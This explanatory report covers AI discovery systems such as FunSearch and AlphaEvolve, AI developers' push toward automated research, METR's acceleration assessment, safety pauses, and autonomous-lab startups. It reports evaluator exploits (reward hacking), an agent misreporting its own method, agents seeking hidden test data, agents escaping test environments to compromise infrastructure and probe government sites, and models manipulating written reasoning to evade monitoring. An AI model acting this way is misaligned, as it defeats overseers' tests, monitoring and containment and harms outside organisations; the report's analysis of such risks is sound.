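# Commercial and scientific pressure toward autonomous discovery agents

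## Proposal tools, score-only pipelines and discovery agents

AI discovery systems are computer programs that search for new scientific or technical results, such as a faster algorithm, an equation that fits a set of measurements or a molecule with a useful property. The field is older than today's language models. In the 1960s and 1970s a group at Stanford built DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data, and later programs such as BACON searched for equations in tables of numbers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the history from these programs to Adam, a robotic system of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and revised the probability it assigned to each. King, who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to make novel discoveries in this way.

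Most current systems use a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and computer code, but they give the model different roles. A *proposal tool* suggests hypotheses, designs or programs and leaves people to choose which to test and to run the tests. One example is Co-Scientist, in which several copies of a language model generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. A *score-only pipeline* adds an *evaluator*, a program or experiment that automatically checks and scores each *candidate* (proposed solution). The model in such a pipeline can act only by submitting candidates to the evaluator. In a *discovery agent*, the model itself decides what to try, runs experiments with tools and acts on the results over many steps. Developers call all three kinds of system "agents", so the label does little to distinguish them.

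Whether agents will displace pipelines depends on what each design delegates to the model. The difference is easiest to see when the designs are applied to the same problem.

### A score-only pipeline, step by step

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, on online bin packing. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately put each into a bin of fixed capacity. It can't move items later, and it aims to use few bins. A common rule, Best Fit, puts each item into the bin with the least remaining space that can still hold it.

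A person first writes the specification, which contains an evaluator, a starting program (here Best Fit) and usually a skeleton. The evaluator runs a candidate on a set of packing problems and counts the bins it uses. The skeleton is fixed code that goes through the items and calls one small function to rate each bin. Only that function changes during the run.

A *fixed search*, meaning a procedure that people designed before the run, then decides what the model sees. FunSearch keeps its archive of programs in separate populations called islands. It picks an island at random, groups the island's programs by their scores on the test problems, and draws a group with probability

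P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a "temperature". A high T makes the draw nearly even; a low T favours the best groups. FunSearch lowers T as the island fills up, then resets it and starts again. Within a group it prefers shorter programs.

The search draws two programs from the archive, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds an empty heading for version 2. The model writes the body. The evaluator then runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or exceeds its time limit. Otherwise, the evaluator scores the program and adds it to the archive. Every four hours, the search clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

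FunSearch repeated this loop about a million times for its published results. On a standard set of packing problems, its best rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for Best Fit. It also found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, with three possible values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. This "cap set" was larger than any previously known in eight dimensions, though only 4 of 140 runs reached it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model uses little context about the problem and serves as a source of varied programs with the occasional interesting idea.

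People still guided the search between runs. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. This led to a bound of 2.2202, so most of the gain came after the researchers had interpreted the first result.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as the successor to FunSearch, with the same loop but every part enlarged. The controller samples a parent program and some others as inspiration, builds a prompt, prompts the model for a list of edits, applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the result. The prompt can include scores, program output and background papers. The model can rewrite files of hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than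 millions, but a single evaluation can take on the order of 100 compute-hours. To save time, the evaluator can put candidates through tests of rising difficulty and drop the weak ones early. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

The candidate is often itself a search program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They gave each candidate a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to the model could then start a search that went through millions of constructions using little compute.

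AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues call a coding agent, is a score-only pipeline by the definitions above, because the model neither chooses which earlier programs to read nor runs anything before it submits. The fit is not perfect, since the model can optionally write instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions alongside the programs.

This approach depends on the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, and Georgiev and colleagues found that it sometimes performs poorly when the score does not rise smoothly as solutions improve. Estimates of the human effort vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the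 hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right, because a clean extremal problem is quick to write down, while working out what one wants from a messier problem takes repeated runs.

### The same problem in the hands of an agent

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave a discovery agent a bin-packing task. Each sequence had 120 items, with sizes from 20 to 100, to pack into bins that held 150. The agent knew these facts but could not see the 100 sequences that the evaluator used. It could edit its program, write and run test scripts, read any earlier program in the archive, and submit. Each submission used part of a fixed budget, and the agent could run up to ten scripts between submissions.

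Peng and colleagues traced one first submission in detail. The agent first generated 400 sequences of its own and ran Best Fit on them. The excess over the theoretical minimum was 6.46%, close to the official 6.55%, so the agent's test was a fair substitute for the official one. The same script showed that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with fewer than 20 units left, which is too little for any item.

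In the next five scripts, the agent tuned a table of scores for different amounts of leftover space. It hit the 60-second limit twice and got the excess no lower than about 6%. In the seventh script, it instead estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free will have wasted by the end, and tried placing each item of size s where U(L) − U(L − s) is largest, which is where the placement removes the most expected waste. The first version did poorly because the agent had no data on empty bins and had set their value to zero. The agent repaired and tuned the rule in two more scripts, checked it in a tenth on four sets of 400 sequences, and then submitted it. On the hidden sequences, the excess fell from 6.553% to 5.392%.

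For example, suppose an item of size 50 arrives and two open bins have 68 and 90 units free. Best Fit chooses the first bin and leaves 18 units that no item can fill. In the agent's final table, U(68) is 9.35 and U(18) is 15.1, so this placement scores −5.75. For the second bin, U(90) is 9 and U(40) is 7, so the score is +2 and the rule places the item there.

FunSearch's rules had converged on much the same strategy of packing tightly only when the fit is very close and otherwise leaving a usable gap. FunSearch got there by scoring many variants, but the agent measured where the waste was and built a rule around the measurement. A score-only pipeline doesn't allow for that measurement because its model can only produce another candidate.

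Peng and colleagues picked this submission to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often agents work so sensibly. The same system wrote worse programs on average when its test scripts were disabled. The agent's account of its own work was also slightly wrong. In its notes, the agent credited the table to policy iteration, but the values came from simple step-by-step tuning. People who rely on an agent's written interpretation, and not just on its score, have to check for such errors.

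### Who directs, who constructs, who judges

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, split program search into three decisions that every such system must make somehow. One is to direct the search: given the results so far, which earlier candidates and ideas deserve more effort? Another is to construct the next candidate. The last is to judge whether that candidate is valid and how good it is. (Their own terms are *govern*, *propose* and *judge*.)

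In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed search procedure directs the work, the model constructs each candidate in a single reply, and the evaluator judges it. Peng and colleagues' agent constructs candidates over many steps and does much of the directing, although the framework still runs several islands and passes good programs between them. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed search altogether. Its agent chooses what to look up in a database of every idea and candidate tried so far. It can follow a classical search rule with one database query and abandon the rule later. In Ai and colleagues' system, a controller outside the coding agent directs the search, while the agent is free to choose how it constructs each candidate.

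None of these designs is meant to let the agent judge itself. But an agent that can read the evaluator can tailor its program to the particular test cases, and the official score then overstates how well the program will do on new ones. This is one way to produce an *evaluator exploit* (usually called reward hacking), a candidate that scores highly without solving the intended task. Ai and colleagues argue that earlier systems, with and without agents, left the evaluator's code readable. That claim is too broad for the field in 2026, because Peng and colleagues hide the evaluator and Farahbakhsh and colleagues run it in isolation from the agent. The worry is still justified, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work were open to reward hacking and had to correct them.

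### Control over the search and reach into the world

Surveys of the field usually rank systems on a single scale of autonomy. The scale in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) runs from assistive software at level 0 to a closed loop at level 4, where results feed back into the next step. At level 2 of the scale in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a system carries out set stages of a study while people still supply the hypothesis. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (independence from the user) from capability (performance on tests). A single autonomy scale helps in judging how much a person still has to do, but it is a poor guide to what a system could disturb, and using two scales helps with that.

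*Control over the search* is the share of decisions about what to try next that the model makes. *Reach into the world* is what the system can affect outside its sandbox (the closed-off computing environment in which it runs), including networks, laboratory equipment and people. Four kinds of system differ considerably on these two dimensions.

| Kind of system | Example | Control over the search | Reach into the world |
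|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only pipeline | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | Low: a fixed search picks what the model sees | Narrow: candidates run only in the evaluator |
| Sandboxed coding agent with a hidden evaluator | AgentDiscover | High: the agent picks what to read, test and submit | Narrow: its own files and tools, plus a channel for submissions |
| Literature-and-data agent | Systems that search papers, analyse data and write reports | High, within a question that a person sets | Medium: outside databases and websites, and the people who act on its reports |
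| Agent that runs a laboratory | Coscientist, which linked language models to web search, code and automated chemistry | High, within the laboratory's range of experiments | Wide: instruments, chemicals and samples |

Control and reach are separate scales, and between the first two rows of the table control rises sharply while reach hardly changes. Peng and colleagues' agent makes all its choices through six tools: three for reading and editing its files, and one each for running a script, submitting, and fetching earlier programs. Letting it run twenty scripts between submissions instead of ten, or choose its own starting point, would give it more control but no new access to anything outside. Reach depends on permissions, which the people who set up the system grant separately.

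A laboratory can also have wide reach while a model controls very little of the search. In a *closed-loop laboratory*, software chooses experiments, machines run them and the results determine the next choice. Eve, the drug-screening robot that followed Adam, handled real compounds, but its learning algorithm only selected the next tests within a screening task that people had laid out. *Autonomous Research Agents* places several systems at its top level for closing the loop, but notes that the loop is mostly mechanical.

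A system can also have a large influence without much reach. Google adopted a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve for its data centres, although AlphaEvolve itself acted only within its evaluator. Engineers could inspect the rule before they used it, but nobody has the same chance to inspect a request that an agent sends over a network by itself.

In practice, code links the scales. An agent that tests its ideas has to run programs it has just written, and so does any pipeline that scores them, so their reach stays narrow only as far as that code is contained. Peng and colleagues' system ran scripts and candidates as ordinary processes on the host machine, with rules about what they could access but no operating-system sandbox. In an early equation-finding run with the test scripts switched off, a candidate found the training data through a file path that an error message had revealed. Peng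 and colleagues then cut down the error messages. In the final runs, agents still tried to get at hidden data through both their scripts and the candidates, but an audit found no successful attempts.

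## What the large AI developers say they are building, and what has slowed them

The largest AI developers want agents that can do research on AI itself. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

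On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, building a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision, on deep learning (training large neural networks) and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, expects the automated researcher to set its own research questions and need less human input.

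OpenAI's intern is a discovery agent that controls the search within a task, but people still decide which tasks are worth doing.

### OpenAI's claim against its own data

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. The August figure measures only running time, including time spent on bad ideas, though Kahn takes it to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output per day.

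OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using six phases from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, because the measure counts tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, and a decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than the project's code.

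Over the previous six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That doesn't contradict the claim, since an intern works under direction. The bigger problem is that the definition mentions tasks of a few days and sets no success rate, while the figures OpenAI highlights stop at eight hours. OpenAI has evidence of real progress, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the company has the intern it describes.

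OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own. The estimated rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents handled 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

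These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, and OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what its staff delegate. Staff who learn what agents do well may give them more of that work, which would raise the rate, but staff who come to trust agents may also try them on harder work, which would lower it. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended research probably produces many such sessions, so the published rates may be a poor measure of how well agents do it.

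Outside tests also suggest that agents do much better when someone else specifies the task. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, described a test in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, recounts a test in which researchers gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

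### Who had the ideas

The November report also drew on interviews about where the ideas behind OpenAI's models came from, which are better evidence about who controls the search than a count of tokens. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) summarises the answers for two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea without help but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with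 all the ideas they named.

These are a few people's memories of joint work, and nobody can easily say who came up with an idea in a long conversation. Still, the change between the two models is in the direction OpenAI predicts. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review.

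OpenAI's staff use the agents heavily despite these faults. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, although OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, so the survey is weaker evidence than the usage that researchers want agents. However, the researchers direct the agents they use themselves.

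OpenAI is more cautious about full *recursive self-improvement* than its target dates suggest. The term refers to AI systems developing their own successors, each better at this than the last. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get there safely, and in November that readers should not take its reporting as a sign that it intends to try.

### Anthropic's index and an outside check

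Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of Claude to misjudge such work could affect the index.

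Anthropic's index isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates because it estimates a share of the company's whole research effort, while OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its researchers delegated. Neither figure directly measures how much faster research goes, and an earlier Anthropic assessment found no sustained twofold acceleration.

A company can automate a lot of work and speed up by much less, because the remaining work holds it back. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts this in a formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

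S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half of a project and agents make it ten times faster, the overall speedup is S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* that Anthropic ran into this effect when Claude wrote so much code that human review became the constraint. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

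The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models improved on that index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

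This result is closer to Anthropic's finding than it first appears. An estimate of 1.9 is still slightly below two, and Anthropic's own figures were already rising. The estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes. METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. But METR did find that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

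METR's estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

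It is even harder to say how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at around 12 times their normal productivity. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. By Amdahl's law, a true twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work would only double the overall pace.

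In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of how employees used the company's models, citing the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This is the most important finding for the choice between agents and tools, because it means a doubled pace is strong evidence that AI helps people do AI research but weak evidence that removing people from the process would speed it up further.

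Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR supports this view in that it found no significant bottleneck that would take effect within twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people set the direction, or AI systems fully take over their own development. Anthropic places itself on the second path.

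### AI research and the natural sciences

Automating AI research is a different goal from automating the natural sciences, and the boldest dates and figures concern only the first. OpenAI's 2028 researcher is meant for deep learning and alignment, and Anthropic's index covers only the work of building AI. OpenAI claims much less for the natural sciences. In a January 2026 report, Kevin Weil, who runs its science programme, described AI as a "scientific collaborator" (OpenAI, 2026). An earlier set of case studies presents GPT-5 as help for researchers under expert oversight. OpenAI warns there that it selected the cases as illustrations and that the model can invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs.

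Agents could bring large gains in AI research but only small ones in chemistry or biology, even if they reason equally well in both. AI experiments run on computers, so an agent can write one, start it and read the result without anyone touching an instrument, and a benchmark often supplies the score. In chemistry or biology, an agent has to wait for samples, machines and measurements.

Google sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service to customers who can supply a starting program and an evaluator, but it is also building systems that take on more of the research process. When it introduced Co-Scientist in February 2025, it called the system a collaborator for experts and said it was not meant to automate science. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain that would work closely with Google's Gemini models.

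Microsoft says it wants to equip other organisations' scientists. In May 2025 it announced Discovery, a platform for researchers to direct teams of specialised agents on tasks from reading the literature to running simulations.

Google could sell either design, so its decision to turn a score-only pipeline into a product suggests that it doesn't expect agents to make such pipelines obsolete soon. A simpler explanation is that many customers have a problem with a clear score and want a program their engineers can inspect. Startups, by contrast, have planned around autonomous laboratories.

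### What the pauses stopped

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. Both companies then held back some of their work.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Some research continued under stronger controls.

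A second restriction followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. From then on, staff could run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, according to figures OpenAI published, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount used for all other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

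These percentages also imply the rough relative sizes of the two groups. If A is the computing power for Astra-class models and O is that for other models, Astra-class models lost 0.592A and other models gained 85% of that, or about 0.503A. This gain equals 0.172O, so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the combined computing power, and the total fell by about 2%.

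OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, that power will shift to other uses. The data are consistent with this, but they cover one company, one kind of training and one week. The baseline was also unusual, because most of the Astra runs between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new safety and security measures. The 59.2% fall therefore doesn't show an equal loss of progress on the model. An hour of computing on a weaker model may also be worth less than an hour on the best one.

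The July shutdown had a much larger effect on total computing power, because it hit a service that many projects shared. When a developer restricts a single model, its researchers can move to its other models and keep developing agents, but a restriction on the infrastructure that agents need is harder to work around.

OpenAI imposed a pause of that broader kind in September, when it stopped training, evaluation and other work involving tool use for its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The pause particularly affected agents, since they work through tools. Anthropic had earlier taken a narrower step, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

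The delays were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the September pause, and its November figures show agent use still rising, with the median researcher's spending in October well above September's. The working time OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, as new hires joined and researchers moved from other work.

### Calls to slow down

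Leading figures at both companies have called for a slower pace. In its June essay, Anthropic asked for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, with a way to verify that everyone complies. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up.

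Developers check an agent partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Pachocki's essay warns that this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate the written reasoning or do complex work without it. He therefore expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress. Score-only pipelines depend less on this monitoring because people can inspect the winning candidate before they use it.

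Pachocki also said the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defensive systems. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because the proposed answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It need not be circular if defenders gain more from each advance than attackers do, but Kahn's account of the essay gives no evidence of that. Treating faster research as a safety measure also weakens the case for restraint inside the company.

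OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The companies that agreed with Amodei remain competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal of evidence from METR's report partly on commercial grounds and partly because the details could show others how to go faster. Anthropic therefore seems to regard its methods for using AI in research as an advantage worth protecting.

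METR's assessment ran from before Amodei's essay until late October. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the company was then preparing for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, as ETV Bharat noted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026).

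## Investment in autonomous laboratories

While the large developers concentrate on AI research, a group of startups wants to give agents instruments, robots and chemical samples. Their founders speak of autonomous laboratories, self-driving laboratories or "AI Science Factories". All are closed-loop laboratories, but the companies differ in how many decisions they plan to give to an AI model.

### What the startups want their systems to decide

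Lila Sciences has the broadest plan. The company, created by the biotech investment firm Flagship Pioneering, wants to automate the whole scientific method, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs*. In Lila Sciences' *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2025), the chief executive describes models that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, learn from the results and start again. People still set the goal, and a good example, according to a Lila executive in Giacobone's *This "Superintelligence Platform" just raised $200m in seed funding* (2026), is to find a catalyst for making green hydrogen that doesn't need iridium, one of the scarcest elements on Earth.

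Periodic Labs is starting with the physical sciences. One founder, Liam Fedus, helped create ChatGPT, and the other, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. Fedus says the goal is "to create an A.I. scientist" (Observer, *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist*, 2025). According to Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup*, the AI reads the literature, forms a hypothesis and directs robots that mix powders, carry out the synthesis and test the product.

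At Radical AI in New York, software predicts the properties of billions of possible materials and picks some to make. The laboratory makes and measures more than 25 alloys in a day and feeds the measurements back into the software. In *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) also reports that the system can read publications and make hypotheses. These abilities make it a discovery agent, because a score-only pipeline could do the rest with the laboratory as its evaluator.

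These accounts describe what the companies intend to build or say they have built. A company could build the entire loop and still have a chemist approve each batch of experiments.

Other startups are building discovery agents without centring the company on a laboratory. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. According to Inc. Russia, its agents propose, run and interpret experiments, starting with machine learning, and the company plans to expand into medicine, materials and energy. The London company Inherent is building a system for people and "self-improving AI" to work on scientific problems together, according to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026). Phylo (2026) offers biologists a workspace where they can hand an agent a complex analysis.

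A startup's first large sale of shares is usually called a seed round, and later rounds are called Series A, B and C. The companies announced most of the amounts in the table, while the valuations come from news reports. Lila's valuations come from Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) and Reuters' *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Periodic's comes from SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025), which relies on an earlier Bloomberg report.

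| Date | Company and amount | Valuation | Stated aim | Decisions meant for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to October 2025 | Lila Sciences: $200M seed, then a Series A of $235M and $115M | About $1.23B in September, above $1.3B in October | "Scientific superintelligence" for biology, chemistry and materials | Hypotheses, experiments and next steps |
| July 2025 | Radical AI: $55M, then a reported $60M Series A | – | New materials, from discovery to manufacture | Which materials to make and test, and what to try next |
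| September 2025 | Periodic Labs: $300M seed | Reported $1B before the new money | An AI scientist for the physical sciences | Hypotheses, synthesis and tests |
| December 2025 | Medra: $52M | – | Robots and AI for laboratory work | How robots carry out and adjust experiments |
| February 2026 | Phylo: $13.5M seed | – | A shared workspace for biologists and agents | The steps of an analysis that a scientist requests |
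| May 2026 | Inherent: $50M seed | – | People and AI making discoveries together | Shared with people |
| Late 2026 | Discovery Loop: $1.2B seed | Undisclosed | Automated research, first in machine learning | Hypotheses, experiments and next steps |

FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit trying to build an AI scientist, spun off Edison Scientific, which raised $70 million in December 2025. Edison's agent reads papers and analyses data but has no laboratory of its own.

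A much larger deal was under discussion in June 2026. Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion at a valuation of about $8.5 billion before the new money, according to the unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). The main investors were to be CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and Nvidia's investment arm. The new investors' share of a company is the amount they put in divided by the valuation after they have put it in:

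share = 2 / (8.5 + 2) ≈ 19%

The price would be more than six times Lila's valuation the previous October. Axios (2026) reported the same figures that day but credited Bloomberg, so both reports rely on the same sources. Lila and CalPERS declined to comment. Talks like these can fail or end at a different price, so the $2 billion does not count as a completed round.

### Why investors want a laboratory

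The usual case for these companies begins with a shortage of text, because developers have already trained their models on most of the good material on the internet. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for ‘Scientific AI Advances’* (2025) estimates the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, says the leading models of 2025 trained on roughly 15 trillion, which is more than that estimated supply. Both accounts nevertheless conclude that more text won't help much.

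Maini thinks the more serious gap is that nobody has written down most of the facts a model would need for physics or chemistry, because nobody has done the experiments. To find out whether a new compound superconducts at a given temperature, someone has to make it and measure it.

The published results are also a biased sample, since researchers rarely publish failures. Suppose 10% of attempts to make a certain kind of compound succeed, and chemists publish 80% of their successes but only 10% of their failures. From 1,000 attempts, 80 successes and 90 failures would be published. A model trained on these results would put the success rate at 47% instead of 10%. A laboratory that records every attempt avoids this error, and its owner can keep the records from competitors.

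Periodic plans to use experimental results as the score in reinforcement learning, so that its models learn from real materials. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025), by Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led Periodic's seed round, gives a similar reason for the investment: current models are strong in mathematics and code but "still terrible at physics, chemistry" and related fields. Midha had a financial interest in saying so, and models have improved a great deal since, but better reasoning wouldn't supply missing measurements.

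The private data a laboratory produces, including failures, is a good argument for owning one but a much weaker argument for putting an agent in charge of it. A fixed search that picks the next sample by a formula also produces such data, as does a team of chemists with good robots. To justify using an agent, a company would have to show that the agent chooses more informative experiments than a fixed search does with the same instruments.

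At Radical AI's pace of 25 alloys a day, a laboratory would need about 110,000 years to test a billion compositions, so the company first uses a prediction model to narrow the field. Companies that run autonomous laboratories are therefore customers for better prediction tools as well as rivals to the companies that make them.

Kimberly Powell, who runs Nvidia's health-care business, gives another reason to automate: "Humans are the primary constraint on the speed of labs." She was speaking about a laboratory that Nvidia and the drugmaker Eli Lilly plan to build in Silicon Valley (Bloomberg, *Nvidia to invest $1 billion with Eli Lilly*, 2026). Nvidia puts the joint investment at $1 billion over five years but hasn't disclosed the financial terms. Robots can work through the night, but they can't make cells grow faster. By Amdahl's law, that waiting time limits how much automation can speed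 up a lab, just as human review limits how much it can speed up coding.

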